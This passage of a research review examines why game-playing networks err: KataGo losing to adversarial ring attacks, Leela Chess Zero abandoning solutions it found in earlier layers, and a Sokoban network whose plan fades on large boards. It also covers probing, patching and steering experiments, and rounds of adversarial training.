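| Ring already broken, an irrelevant stone moved | Nothing unusual |

Retraining changed these channels in much the same way as breaking the ring did. Together with the control pair, this is good evidence that the channels are related to the failure. It doesn't show that they count liberties, and several details suggest that they don't.

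Both channels changed across the whole board, but a liberty count for the ring should mainly affect points on or near the ring. The activations at layer 25 were fairly similar between the two positions, and a convolution can't carry a change across the board in one layer. The change may therefore have come from global pooling, which can add the same amount to a channel at every point. Small differences may also have already spread across the board by layer 25 and been amplified by the next layer.

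The sign of the activations in these channels also depended on whose turn it was. This fits an estimate of who is winning better than a plain liberty count, because KataGo makes its predictions from the point of view of the player to move.

The fainter change in the living ring also fits this reading. Wang and colleagues suggest it is fainter because the group is alive regardless of the illusion the ring creates. In that case, the channels reflect how the mistake affects KataGo's evaluation more than they reflect the ring's shape. However, the change may also be fainter because the network already treats the incomplete ring as partly a ring.

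The ring has the same number of liberties in both versions of each pair, so the activations must differ for some other reason. The network might count more liberties in the closed ring, find an extra eye, or count correctly and then use the count differently. We can't tell which from a change in M4, because nobody has established which M4 values correspond to five or ten liberties. The researchers also warn that these channels may not be the root cause, since the retrained versions begin to differ several layers earlier.

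The depth of these differences also doesn't show whether KataGo overcounts liberties or misuses a correct count. By layer 21, the network has applied about 40 convolutions, enough for a liberty total to go once around a ring of 40 stones, so either an overcount or a correct count could have built up by then. Retraining barely changed the first 11 layers. If those layers pass liberty totals along the stones, retraining may have left the counting alone and changed how the network uses the result, but this is only a guess based on one position.

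### A Go engine without convolutions

If the problem comes from convolutions, an engine without them might avoid it. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* tests this with an engine built on a 16-layer vision transformer. The researchers trained it only on games against itself, so it couldn't have picked up the weakness from a convolutional engine's games. They estimate that with 32,768 visits it plays about as well as the strongest human professionals.

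The transformer-based engine was still vulnerable. Without further training, the original ring attacker beat it in 2.5% of games when the engine had 512 visits. A version of the attacker trained against it won 78% of games when the engine had 65,536 visits. The engine misjudges ring positions on boards as small as 11 by 11. The researchers conclude that convolutions aren't the cause and suspect self-play training, or deep learning more generally. They leave open whether a much deeper transformer, or some other design, would solve the problem.

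Pelrine also beat this engine with a ring attack. *Vision transformer* reports that he deliberately gave the groups around the ring plenty of liberties, so that the engine would have to detect the danger early to avoid losing. His plan worked, which suggests that the engine detects the danger late, but one game can't show whether it miscounts liberties.

This result is strong evidence that the problem isn't limited to convolutional networks, but weaker evidence against double-counting. A transformer still has to work out which stones are linked by a chain of connections into the same group. It could learn to follow the chain from stone to stone and make the same mistake on a ring. The two networks could also fail for different reasons.

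This result weakens Wu's argument that convolutions make the mistake likely. It doesn't contradict any prediction he made, because he had written before the experiment that he had no idea whether a transformer would do better. The other half of his explanation, that rings are rare in self-play, applies equally well to both engines.

*Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* goes further and claims that the best Go engines fail to represent cyclic shapes at all. It infers this from their repeated losses to new ring attacks, without measuring their activations. The claim seems too strong for KataGo, because M4 and K15 change at layer 26 when the ring closes. Some information about the ring therefore reaches that layer, even if the network uses it incorrectly.

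### Testing KataGo's liberty count

No published study appears to have trained a liberty probe on KataGo's activations in these positions. The closest work on a self-play Go engine is perhaps that of Tomlin and colleagues, whose probes predicted whether a comment contained the word "atari". A group in atari has exactly one liberty, and KataGo's input already marks such groups. In the LessWrong discussion where Wu set out his hypothesis, Haoxing Du mentioned that one group of researchers had looked into a problem related to liberty counting but hadn't got very far. Du nevertheless thought it was probably not that hard to get a rough idea of why the ring attack works.

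A suitable experiment could use the minimal pairs and go as follows:

1. **Confirm the failure.** Take a KataGo network from before the retraining and turn search off. Keep only pairs in which it misjudges the closed ring but judges the broken one roughly correctly.
2. **Train a probe on ordinary groups.** Use groups with four or more liberties and no large loops, including long, winding ones. Give the probe the same weights at every stone, let it read the neighbouring points too, and train a separate one for each layer.
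3. **Test this probe on the pairs.** Vary the liberty count and the length of the ring separately, and always keep at least four liberties.
4. **Train another probe on rings.** Test it on rings from other games, with both versions of a pair in the same set.

Both probes need the usual comparisons with the raw input, an untrained network and group size. Safe groups tend to have more liberties, so a probe trained on ordinary groups might learn to predict safety instead. It would then give a high reading for any ring that KataGo wrongly evaluates as safe, which would look as if KataGo had overcounted the liberties. To prevent this, the training set should include dead groups with many liberties and living groups with few.

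The probe trained on ordinary groups should read about 5 on a broken ring with five liberties. If it doesn't, it may be failing on long groups in general, and its readings on closed rings would be hard to interpret. If it passes this check, the possible results for a closed ring with five liberties are as follows:

| What happens in the network | Ordinary-group probe | Effect of adding one liberty | Ring-trained probe on new rings |
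|---|---|---|---|
| It overcounts | Well above 5, often rising from layer to layer | Reading rises by more than 1 | May still predict 5, by scaling the overcount down |
| It counts correctly but doesn't use the count | About 5 | Reading rises by about 1 | About 5 |
| It has no count for rings | Unrelated to the true count | No consistent change | No better than the baselines |
| It has a correct count that the ordinary-group probe can't read | Wrong, with no fixed pattern | No consistent change | About 5, and better than the baselines |

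Adding a liberty is the most specific test of Wu's hypothesis. In the worked example, one more liberty raises the reading by four after 24 steps, because it has been counted twice in each direction. In a ring of 24 stones, it would raise the reading by only two. A probe that fails for an unrelated reason is unlikely to produce this pattern.

Telling the last two rows apart requires the ring-trained probe, but that probe can't rule out an overcount. If every ring in its training set had 12 stones, it could learn to divide by four and predict the true count from a reading of 20. Varying the length of the rings makes this harder, though the probe might still decode the length from the activations. When the two probes disagree, the readings on ordinary groups and the effect of adding a liberty are better evidence.

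A correct probe reading of 5 liberties would show that KataGo represents the count, but not that the count should have changed its evaluation. The network may rely on fighting liberties and represent the literal count only as a by-product. Researchers should therefore repeat the experiment with fighting liberties as the target, and again with eyes. Eyes may be the easiest of the three to interpret, because the network only has to distinguish zero, one, and two or more. If the network overcounted eyes, the probe would read two eyes in a ring that has only one real eye.

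The same probes could also show what retraining changed. Researchers would train them again on a retrained network and test them on rings that this network now judges correctly. If the original network overcounted liberties and the new probes read about 5, retraining has probably repaired the count. If they still read about 20 but the ownership head predicts that the opponent will own the ring, the network has learned to recognise these rings as exceptions and could still misjudge a ring of a new shape.

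## Testing whether the network uses what it represents: chess puzzles solved inside and missed on the board

To find out whether KataGo uses a liberty count that a probe can read, researchers would have to change the activations and check whether the move changes too. The most detailed study to do this for an engine's mistakes is *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, in which Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) examined thousands of chess puzzles that Leela Chess Zero's network gets wrong even though one of its earlier layers favours the winning move. They argue that the network finds the solution by looking ahead, and that its last layers then replace it with a safer move.

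### Three ways to change the activations

For every intervention, researchers first run the network normally on a position to get a baseline output. They then run it again and change some activations partway through.

- For an ablation, they replace the chosen activations with zeros, or with their average over many positions, and let the remaining layers continue as usual. If the output barely changes, the network probably didn't need those activations in this position, or it had the same information elsewhere.
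- For patching, they swap in activations from a run on a second position, as Du did with ladder breakers in Go. If the two positions differ in only one fact, a change in the output shows that those activations carry something related to that fact.
- For steering, they choose a direction, which is a list of numbers with one for each activation, and add a multiple of it to the activations. A probe's weights can supply the direction. A larger multiple gives a stronger push, and a negative one pushes the opposite way.

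Suppose an invented Go network decides whether to save a ring of stones by computing

urgency = 7 − c − d

The surrounding group has 7 liberties. Activation c holds the ring's liberty count, and activation d grows with the network's lead. The network saves the ring if the urgency is above zero.

| Intervention | c | d | Urgency | Move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 3 | −1 | Plays elsewhere |
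| Patch c from a board where the ring has 3 liberties | 3 | 3 | 1 | Saves the ring |
| Ablate d by setting it to zero | 5 | 0 | 2 | Saves the ring |
| Steer d down by 2 | 5 | 1 | 1 | Saves the ring |

The patch shows that the network uses the liberty count. The other two interventions show that the lead keeps it from saving a ring with five liberties.

Setting c to zero would also make this network save the ring, but that result would be hard to interpret. A group with no liberties is off the board, so c is never zero in a real position. The later layers of a real network have been trained only on activations from real positions, and their response to other activations may not reflect how they normally work. Patching reduces this risk because the new values come from a real position, but it can still create a combination of values that no position would produce.

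Researchers can design an intervention to stay closer to normal activations. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, studied a network with a memory that plays Sokoban, a puzzle game about pushing boxes onto targets. They cleared the stored value of certain channels and let the network recompute it from the previous screen alone, so the channels lost only what the network had stored over several moves. Doing this to the 59 channels that seemed to hold the network's plan lowered its solve rate by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels. The same intervention on a random 37 of the 59 still lowered it by 41.3%, so the number of channels doesn't explain the difference.

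For any intervention, a random change of the same size is a useful control. If both have the same effect, we learn nothing about the chosen activations.

### Look-ahead in Leela Chess Zero

Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, tested whether Leela's network considers future moves when it plays without search. The network is a transformer with 15 layers, numbered 0 to 14, and each layer has 768 activations for every square of the board. In each layer, 24 attention heads first move information between squares, then a feed-forward step processes each square separately. Each head computes a 64 × 64 table of weights that set how much information each square receives from every other.

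Sandmann and colleagues describe and repeat the method of Jenner and colleagues, who chose puzzles with one clearly best line of at least three moves: the player's first move, the opponent's reply, and the player's next move. To exclude puzzles that simple rules of thumb could solve, Jenner and colleagues kept only those where a weaker network gave the first move a probability below 5%. They also excluded puzzles that Leela's network failed to solve.

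For the patching test, the researchers made a small change to each board, such as adding or removing a pawn, that made Leela's network rate the winning move much lower but hardly changed the weaker network's rating. They then copied activations from the changed board into the run on the original board, one square at a time. Patching the square where the third move would land had an unusually large effect on the probability of the first move. This would be surprising if later moves played no part in the network's choice.

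They also found attention heads through which the first move's target square takes information from the third move's target square. Setting the single attention weight between those squares to zero often made the right move much less likely. Finally, they trained probes to predict the third move by scoring pairs of squares by their activations, first to find where the piece would land and then where it would come from.

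Cruz (2025) extended this work in *Understanding the Learned Look-Ahead Behavior of Chess Neural Networks* and identified more heads that pass on information about future moves. Together, these results suggest that the network looks at least two moves past the current one on puzzles it solves. Sandmann and colleagues asked whether it also looks ahead on puzzles it fails.

### Reading a move from every layer

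To find where a solution disappears, they needed to know which move each layer favours, so they adapted a technique called the logit lens. To read layer 8, for instance, they ran the network normally up to that layer, zeroed everything the later layers would add, and gave the result to the policy head. They kept the steps that rescale the activations between layers, because the policy head takes rescaled activations as input.

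This is a large ablation, and the policy head was never trained to interpret its results. Training a small decoder for each layer could make the readings more reliable, but the usual decoders learn to reproduce the final output, which would tend to hide the disagreements the researchers were looking for.

As a check, the readings played chess against each other. On the Elo scale of playing strength, the reading from layer 5 scored 993, layer 11 1,117, layer 13 1,670 and the complete network 2,268. The readings are therefore meaningful, although a weak early reading could reflect either weak chess or a poor translation into moves.

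In one puzzle, Black can force checkmate in two moves by capturing on f1 with the queen. The readings give these probabilities:

| Layer | Queen captures on f1 | Queen moves to c8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45.7% | 0.02% |
| 10 | 59.3% | 0.04% |
| 12 | 88.3% | 0.07% |
| 13 | 30.6% | 2.4% |
| Final output | 5.8% | 37.0% |

The winning capture leads until layer 13 and then falls far behind a quiet queen move that loses the game.

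The researchers searched about 900,000 puzzles from the chess site Lichess for similar cases. They used the earlier study's filters but selected puzzles in which the right first move ranked highest at some earlier layer but not in the final output. They also required the full network to give each of the player's later moves a probability above 50% once the preceding moves had been played. This left 8,648 "forgotten" puzzles, compared with 23,601 that the network solved. The same pattern of finding and losing solutions appears in several other Leela networks.

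Most forgotten solutions are forcing. About 77% begin with a check and 78% with a capture (many do both), and nearly half end in checkmate. A sacrifice is involved in 87.3% of the puzzles. In 68.3% of the puzzles, the network prefers a quiet move.

### Lucky hits and real solutions

Checking this many layers makes it more likely that the right move will rank first in one of them by chance. The risk is greater because early layers tend to favour captures, and most of the solutions are captures. In the example above, the winning capture already leads at layer 0, but the other three leading moves there are also queen captures, so its lead is weak evidence that the network has solved the puzzle. By layer 12, the probability of the winning capture has risen to 88.3% while the others have dropped to a few percent or less, which is harder to attribute to a general bias towards captures.

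Sandmann and colleagues offer several kinds of evidence that these solutions were not luck. First, they repeated the patching test on the 5,597 forgotten puzzles that suited it. Patching the third move's target square again had an unusually large effect in the middle and late layers. They counted look-ahead as present if patching this square lowered the probability of the right move by a larger amount than 95% of patches to random squares did. By this measure, 85.9% of the puzzles showed look-ahead.

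The network receives the previous seven positions of the game as well as the current board, and the boards the researchers altered for this test no longer followed from those positions. The researchers therefore repeated the test with the history replaced by copies of the current board, and again with a version of the network that ignores history. Both repeats gave similar results.

Next, they ablated a single attention weight in one head at layer 12, which lets the first move's target square draw on information from the third's. They measured the effect in log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)), which shows changes clearly even when the probability p is small. In 61.6% of the puzzles, removing this one weight had a larger effect than removing the head's other 4,095 weights together. In the example, removing it lowered the probability of the winning capture from 5.8% to 1.0%, a drop of about 1.8 in log-odds.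 So even the small probability left in the final output depends partly on look-ahead.

However, this doesn't establish that look-ahead put the right move on top in an earlier layer. To test that, the researchers took 2,068 puzzles in which look-ahead was present and the right move still led at layer 13. They cut the same weight and read layer 13 again:

| What they cut | Right move no longer leads |
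|---|---|
| The look-ahead weight at layer 12 | 29.9% |
| All other weights in that head | 9.8% |
| The largest other weight in that head | 5.8% |
| The look-ahead weight and a similar one at layer 13 | 44.4% |

This is the best evidence that the intermediate solutions aren't luck, because it ties them to a specific computation. The researchers consider these figures lower bounds, since information about future moves can take other routes. However, the test covers only the 3,781 of the 8,648 puzzles in which the right move still ranked first at layer 13. In the rest, the move had lost first place earlier, and in some of those it may have ranked first only because of a simple preference for captures or checks.

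Two of the four additional heads from Cruz's work had a similar effect on forgotten puzzles, and the other two had no visible effect. The process therefore seems largely intact on these puzzles, though the effects are somewhat smaller than on solved ones. The researchers attribute the smaller effects to the right move's lower starting probability, which leaves less for an intervention to remove.

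### What the probes and the value head add

Probes predicted the third move with up to 79% accuracy on forgotten puzzles and 90% on solved ones. The researchers had to give the probe the square where the correct first move lands, because the network's own first move is wrong in forgotten puzzles by definition. The results therefore show that the continuation can be read from the network given the correct first move, but not that the network has chosen that move.

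Probes on an untrained network also get some third moves right, and they too do worse on forgotten puzzles than on solved ones. Part of the gap between 79% and 90% may therefore come from the puzzles themselves. The interventions are more convincing because they test whether the trained network's choice depends on the information.

In 97.0% of forgotten puzzles, the value head gives the player a better chance of winning after the right move than after the network's choice. This compares positions after the moves, so it isn't independent evidence that the value head detected the win beforehand. In the original puzzle positions, its average estimate is a 21.6% chance of winning, 42.1% of drawing and 36.3% of losing. After the right move, the average chance of winning rises to 75.6%.

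The two heads therefore make the same mistake before the move. The researchers also averaged the value head's estimates after every legal move, weighting each by the policy head's probability for that move. The average winning chance was 23.0%, close to the value head's direct estimate of 21.6%. Just over half of the 23.0% came from the right move, even though the policy head gave that move only a small probability.

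### The shift towards safe moves

The last layer seems to do most of the damage. In 63.4% of forgotten puzzles, the right move still leads after the last attention step, so the only step left to remove it is the final feed-forward one. To find out what changes in the late layers, Sandmann and colleagues measured how strongly each layer's preferred moves promote safety. They used the evaluation terms from Stockfish 8 that McGrath and colleagues had used as concepts. For each position and layer, they computed

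preference = sum over legal moves of (probability of the move × change in the concept after the move)

Suppose a sacrifice lowers Stockfish's score for the player's own king safety by 20 and a quiet move raises it by 10. A layer that gives the sacrifice a probability of 70% and the quiet move 30% has a preference of −11, while a later layer that gives them 20% and 80% has a preference of +4.

Across 10,000 positions from games between engines, the late layers put increasing weight on protecting the player's king and reducing the opponent's threats, and less on creating threats and exposing the opponent's king. This shift fits the quiet moves in forgotten puzzles, but it may occur alongside the override without causing it.

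The researchers therefore steered the network against this preference. For each of the 768 activations, they calculated how a small increase would change the complete network's preference for a concept. They averaged the results over all squares and over the engine games, and scaled the resulting direction v to length 1. At every square, they then changed the activations h to

h + α × (average length of the activations at that layer) × v

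They tried steering strengths α between −1.5 and 1.5 on a separate set of 10,000 puzzles. For each of 200 random splits, they chose the strength on one half and tested it on the other. The best result came from steering at layer 13, just before the override, to make the network give less weight to reducing the opponent's threats. This raised the solve rate from 88.6% to 92.4%. Steering in random directions helped much less.

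With α fixed at −0.5, the steered network solved 519 more puzzles but failed 129 that it had previously solved. The researchers then removed 53 puzzles from the forgotten collection that also appeared in the first set, and the same setting recovered 71.7% of the rest. This is a fair test of the setting because the forgotten collection played no part in choosing it.

### What steering proves about the cause

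Steering may simply have made the network choose more forcing moves. Nearly all forgotten solutions (98.3%) begin with a capture, a check or a sacrifice, so almost any push towards such moves should help. To test this, the researchers measured how well each of 31 Stockfish concepts separates captures, checks, sacrifices and quiet moves from the other candidate moves. Concepts that separated them better also tended to work better for steering, but the correlations with two measures of success were only moderate (0.45 and 0.37). Three of the four safety concepts did clearly better than this relationship predicts, while the fourth, the safety of the player's own king, did only slightly better.

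Steering also solved 34.4% of the puzzles that no layer had solved, compared with 62.4% of the forgotten ones in the same set. These percentages imply that about 240 of the 519 additional puzzles were ones no layer had solved. For those, steering can't have restored a solution that an earlier layer preferred. It may have helped weak look-ahead information determine the move, or just made the network favour the kind of move that wins puzzles.

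Sandmann and colleagues expect steering to help with puzzles generally, because the winning move in a puzzle often conflicts with habits that work well in ordinary games. This explanation is reasonable, but it means 71.7% isn't the share of failures in which the network had already found the answer. The higher success rate on forgotten puzzles still suggests that the network recovers a solution more easily if it had already found it.

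Steering at an earlier layer gives more direct evidence about the override. The researchers pushed the network towards attacking the opponent's king at layer 2, near the start of the network, and this recovered 240 forgotten puzzles. The readings from the middle layers hardly changed. About three quarters of the right move's gain in log-odds came in the final layer, which now reduced the move's chances in only 32% of these puzzles. The steering therefore seems to have worked mainly by weakening the override in the final layer.

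So a learned preference for safety probably contributes to many of these failures. The study doesn't identify which parts of the final layer implement this preference, and its causal tests cover only one network. The solve rates come from puzzles, where bold moves are unusually likely to be right, so they don't show whether the steered network would play better in complete games.

### Whether training or search would correct the mistake

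The policy head learns to predict the search's visits, so it might be wrong about these puzzles because the search is wrong too. Sandmann and colleagues tested this by running Leela's self-play search on every forgotten puzzle, with the settings that had produced the network's training data. On average, 93.1% of the visits went to the right move, which received the most visits in 99.4% of the puzzles. If these positions had occurred in training, the training formula would have pushed the network towards the solution.

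Layer 13 was closer than the final output to this target in 77.5% of forgotten puzzles, but in only 7.3% of solved ones. The researchers suggest that the final layer learned a preference that works in ordinary games and applied it to rare positions where it doesn't. They think these positions probably never appeared in training.

They also ran the complete engine with its normal settings and different limits on the search. For comparison, they built a version whose policy head reads layer 13. The table gives the share of forgotten puzzles in which each version plays the right first move:

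| Maximum visits | Normal network | Policy read from layer 13 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 43.7% |
| 8 | 53.7% | 75.3% |
| 32 | 78.3% | 86.4% |
| 128 | 92.0% | 94.8% |
| 800 | 97.8% | 98.6% |
| 2,048 | 99.1% | 99.3% |

The 0% in the first row follows from how the researchers selected the puzzles. A short search corrects most of the failures, because the value head usually scores the position as winning once the right move has been played. The search only has to try that move, which takes longer when the policy head gives it a low probability. Reading layer 13 speeds up the search on these puzzles, but it isn't a better way to play overall. Without search, it finds the right move in only 76.7% of the puzzles that the normal network solves, and its rating in complete games is about 600 points lower.

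Search helps far less with KataGo's rings, probably because KataGo's network can keep misjudging the position for many moves after the mistake.

### A plan that fades in Sokoban

The Sokoban network shows a different kind of failure, in which the solution never forms. Taufeeque and colleagues found that some channels represent the planned path. A high activation at a square means a box or the player will move from that square in the channel's direction. The network's 3×3 convolutions extend the path step by step, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, until the two parts meet.

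Taufeeque and colleagues first checked that these channels affect play. They edited the channels for the player's own movement to make the network choose a different move, and succeeded in 53.2% of attempts, compared with 20.7% for edits based on an earlier probe for the same information. They explain that the probe had also given weight to channels that merely correlate with the plan. An accurate probe can therefore be a poor guide to which channels to edit.

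The network trained on 10×10 boards and can solve some larger ones. But on a 40×40 board, the activations along a path weaken as the path gets longer, and the plan can't extend beyond 10 to 15 squares, so the part of the path that starts at the box never connects with the part that starts at the target.

Multiplying the weights that update and maintain the plan by 1.2 makes the signal last longer. With this change, the network solved zigzag levels up to 25×25, compared with 15×15 before. It also solved a 40×40 version of another level that it had solved at 20×20 but not at 30×30.

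Such a small change can matter because losses compound from square to square. If a signal keeps 85% of its strength at each square, only about 9% remains after 15 squares. Multiplying each step by 1.2 raises 85% to 102%, so the signal no longer fades. Multiplying by 1.4 raises it to 119%, so the signal grows at every step. The real network limits how large its activations can become, but it also has trouble with stronger changes. With a factor of 1.4 on a 40×40 level, the plan got stuck in a loop and activations elsewhere changed chaotically. On much larger boards, the signal still faded with the smaller correction.

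The network's normal output works only on 10×10 boards, so the researchers used a small probe to choose its moves on larger ones. The probe is imperfect and could have caused some failures. But multiplying the weights fixed the failures above with the same probe in place, which suggests that the fading plan was the main problem. The network had no finished plan in these cases, so changing how it chooses between finished plans wouldn't have helped.

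### Tracing one missed checkmate

The steering experiments in chess suggest a general preference for safety, but they don't show the computation behind any one mistake. In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) try to trace that computation in a different Leela network, BT4. They trained replacements that imitate each attention and feed-forward step as a sum of many features. Only a few features are active at a time, which makes it easier to tell what each one responds to. For example, one marks squares that the player's bishop can reach, and another marks squares from which the opponent's queen threatens checkmate.

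To find out which features matter for a move, they steer each one with

new activations = old activations + α × (the feature's contribution)

The experiment sets α to −1, which removes exactly what the feature added, and measures how this changes the move's probability and the activity of later features. The strongest effects form a map of how the network gets from the board to the move.

Three chess players rated how consistently the features respond to one kind of situation, on a scale from 1 to 5. Features from the feed-forward steps averaged 4.15 and those from attention averaged 3.73, compared with 2.05 for the network's individual neurons. However, some labels fit only part of what a feature does. For the feature about checkmate threats from the opponent's queen, the label was correct in 67% of the cases where the feature was active, and the feature was active in only 10% of the cases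 the label describes.

In one position, White can checkmate immediately by capturing on h7 with the queen. BT4 gives this move a probability of 28.8%, but gives a pawn capture on g7 35.8%. The map for the checkmate shows that the network passes on information about the bishop on d3, which supports the queen, and accounts for the squares that Black's rook on f7 defends. Lin and colleagues trace the network's uncertainty to features that give too much weight to defensive considerations involving the pawn on g2, and support this explanation with targeted interventions.

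This resembles the preference for safety in forgotten puzzles and connects the mistake to a particular part of the board. But the move the network prefers is also a capture with check, so a simple preference for quiet moves doesn't explain the case. The researchers describe the excessive weight on defence as a possible mechanism for the network's blind spots.

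## Deciding between a capability limit and misdirected computation

Leela's lost puzzles look like a clear case of misdirected computation, because an earlier layer ranks the winning move first and the last layers replace it. But finding an answer inside a network isn't enough to show that the network was capable of playing the right move. For a group in Go whose danger the engine misjudges, the full argument would be:

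1. A probe can read the relevant fact, such as the liberty count, on the positions the network misjudges.
2. Later layers can use the fact in the form in which the probe finds it.
3. The right move follows from the fact by a step the network can carry out.
4. The network outputs a wrong move all the same.

If all of these premises are true, the failure isn't a capability limit, because the network could compute everything it needed to choose the right move. But any of them could be false, and a probe alone supports only the first.

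### Whether the fact is there when the network errs

A probe can have high overall accuracy but do poorly on the positions the network misjudges, because those may be a small share of the test set. Suppose a probe predicts whether a group is in danger, and researchers test it on 1,000 positions. The network judges 900 of them correctly, and the probe is right on 855 of these (95%). On the 100 that the network misjudges, the probe is right on 50. Its overall accuracy is 90.5%, but it may be doing no better than guessing on the misjudged positions, which are the ones the researchers need to explain.

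Researchers should report the probe's results on the misjudged positions separately. They should also include similar rings that are safe, because a probe that classified every ring as endangered would score 100% on a set of lost rings. Since a 40-block network offers 40 layers to probe, one may score well by chance, so researchers should choose the layer on one set of positions and test it on another.

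### Whether any later layer reads it

A probe may detect information that no later layer uses. In Leela Zero, for example, Du found channels that seemed to play out a ladder but had no effect on the ladder move.

The best way to test whether later layers use the liberty count is to change it, starting with positions the network gets right. If patching in a lower count makes the network defend an ordinary group, then later layers do use the count. Starting with the misjudged position is less informative because a later computation may override the count there. Changing the count may then have no effect, just as if no layer used it.

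This also affects which probe to trust. If a probe trained on ordinary groups also reads the true count on rings, the count is probably stored in the usual form, which later layers have learned to use. If only a probe trained on rings can read it, the count may be in a form that the rest of the network can't use.

The network also has to compute the fact early enough to use it. If it finishes counting a group's liberties two blocks before the output, only four convolutions remain to compare that count with the enemy's liberties and find a move that helps.

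### Whether failing to use a fact is itself a limit

The hardest objection is that a network can compute the relevant facts but not a later step needed to choose the right move. Suppose it computes that a ring has five liberties and the group around it has seven, but never compares the two numbers. Choosing the right move requires the comparison as much as the counts, so the failure looks like a capability limit. The same reasoning could extend to every later step, and then no failure would count as misdirected computation, because any network that plays a wrong move has failed to compute something.

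One way to stop this regress is to show that the network performs the step in other positions. If it correctly judges a broken ring with five liberties against seven, it can compare the counts, or at least do something equivalent. If it then fails on the closed ring with the same counts, the cause is not a general inability to compare them.

Another way to decide is to repair the output with an intervention too simple to supply the missing step. Sandmann and colleagues steered Leela by pushing the network in the same direction in every puzzle, so the steering can't encode which move wins in a particular one. That information must come from the network, although a general push towards forcing moves would solve some puzzles anyway. Training a small extra network on the last layer would be much less convincing, because the extra network might learn to solve the puzzles itself. Flexible probes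 have the same problem.

This only partly answers the objection. A network may be able to carry out a step only under easy conditions, and whether we say that it can't do so under harder ones, or that it can but doesn't, is partly a matter of wording. But the two descriptions suggest different fixes, so it is more useful to ask which fix would work.

### Whether the output is an error by the network's own standard

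The policy head is trained to predict which moves a search will rank highest. If the network chooses a losing move and the search also ranks that move highest, the network has learned its task correctly, and the fault is in the training target.

Sandmann and colleagues ruled this out for the lost puzzles, where the training target strongly favours the right move. The search also gave that move the highest value in 99.5% of the puzzles, so a longer search would only have made the target favour it more.

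No comparable measurement exists for KataGo's rings, and the training target may well be wrong there. In the ten last-chance positions described earlier, KataGo's search missed the saving move with 1,600 visits. A policy head trained on such searches would learn to repeat the mistake. The value head learns from game results, which should correct the mistake, but in self-play the opponent has the same weakness and may never make the capture. If so, training would have done little to make the network use its liberty count on rings, even if that count were accurate.

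### Where a faulty algorithm fits

If KataGo counts the liberties of a ring several times, as Wu suspects, the argument above can fail. A probe trained on rings might still recover the true count of 5 from an internal count of 20. Later layers would treat the group as safe, since groups with 20 liberties usually are. The network would then appear to have computed the right count without using it, when in fact it had used a wrong one.

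The network has a method of counting and enough layers to apply it, so calling this only a capability limit would be misleading. More layers might even make the overcount worse. Researchers could test this diagnosis by patching the internal count from 20 to 5. If KataGo then evaluated the ring as endangered, the wrong count would be the cause of the error.

The "faulty algorithm" category also overlaps with misdirected computation. For example, Leela's late preference for safe moves is a rule that works on common positions and fails on rare ones. Some failures need both kinds of description, because "faulty algorithm" describes why a computation fails, while "capability limit" and "misdirected computation" describe whether the network had what it needed.

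### What search can add

More search seems like a natural test, because if a few extra visits correct a mistake, the network may have been close to the right answer. Eight visits are enough to correct over half of the lost puzzles, whereas KataGo still loses to the ring attack with millions of visits.

But a quick repair by search shows only that the network evaluates the position correctly after the right move is played. Search could equally help a network that had never found the move. A slow repair shows that the error persists through many successive positions, which could happen with any of the three kinds of failure. Search therefore helps locate the error, but it can't distinguish a capability limit from misdirected computation.

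### Retraining KataGo on rings

Further training might be more informative. If a network already computes the relevant fact, a small adjustment to its later layers should fix the failure. Otherwise, the network has to learn the computation first, which should take longer.

KataGo's developers ran something close to this test when they tried to fix the ring weakness. From mid-December 2022, about 0.08% of KataGo's self-play games started from positions in which the attack was already under way, and the rest were ordinary self-play. Wu had selected these positions by hand from games played by Wang and colleagues' attacker. Starting this late probably helps because the capture is then close enough for the search to find.

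Before the change, the attacker won every game against the strongest network playing without search. Its win rate fell steadily over the following months. It won 118 of 2,000 games (5.9%) against a network from May 2023, and KataGo won all 400 games when it used 1,600 visits per move.

The later network's larger size doesn't explain the fall from 100% to 5.9%. It had 60 blocks and the earlier network had 40, but the attacker had also won all 50 games against a 60-block network from just before the change, even though that network had 200 visits per move. Networks of three different designs also improved at about the same rate relative to the amount of new training data they received.

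Wang and colleagues then continued training their attacker against the retrained networks. The attacker won 188 of 400 games (47%) against the May 2023 network with 4,096 visits, and 7 of 40 (17.5%) with 100,000 visits. It still won by capturing rings, but in the game the researchers show, the ring was in the middle of one side instead of a corner.

The new attacker's win rate against the original network at 4,096 visits dropped from 97% to 56%. Perhaps the two networks misjudge somewhat different rings. The attacker may also have lost some of its old skills because it no longer trained against the original network.

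### How the later defences failed

*Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* follows up by testing stronger defences. KataGo's developers had meanwhile added ring positions found by online players, raising the share of games that began from special positions to a few tenths of a percent. In February 2024 they also added positions from two of the researchers' new attacks.

In a separate experiment, the researchers alternated between training a KataGo network and training an attacker for nine rounds. In each round, 18% of the network's training games were against the latest attacker. The network soon won over 95% of these games with 256 visits, but it rarely reached 100%, even though the attackers were weak players. The researchers also tested the vision-transformer engine, which had no special training against rings.

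The table shows how new attackers did against each defence. The May 2023 results come from Wang and colleagues, and the rest from *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* and *Positional adversarial training*, a page on the researchers' website.

| Network | New attack | Visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, May 2023 | Ring in a new place | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, May 2023 | Ring in a new place | 100,000 | 17.5% |
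| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring around a distinctive inner shape | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring around a distinctive inner shape | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | "Gift" attack, without a ring | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Bigger, oblong ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Ring around a very small group | 65,536 | 42% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Long ring, with many stones in atari | 512 | 81% |
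| KataGo after nine rounds | Long ring, with many stones in atari | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Ring on a crowded board | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences made attacks harder. The long ring almost stopped working at 4,096 visits, and training new attackers took 18 times as much computing power as training the network over the nine rounds. But to a person, these rings would differ only slightly and be about equally easy to defend against. The researchers conclude that what the network learns from one kind of ring doesn't carry over smoothly to the next.

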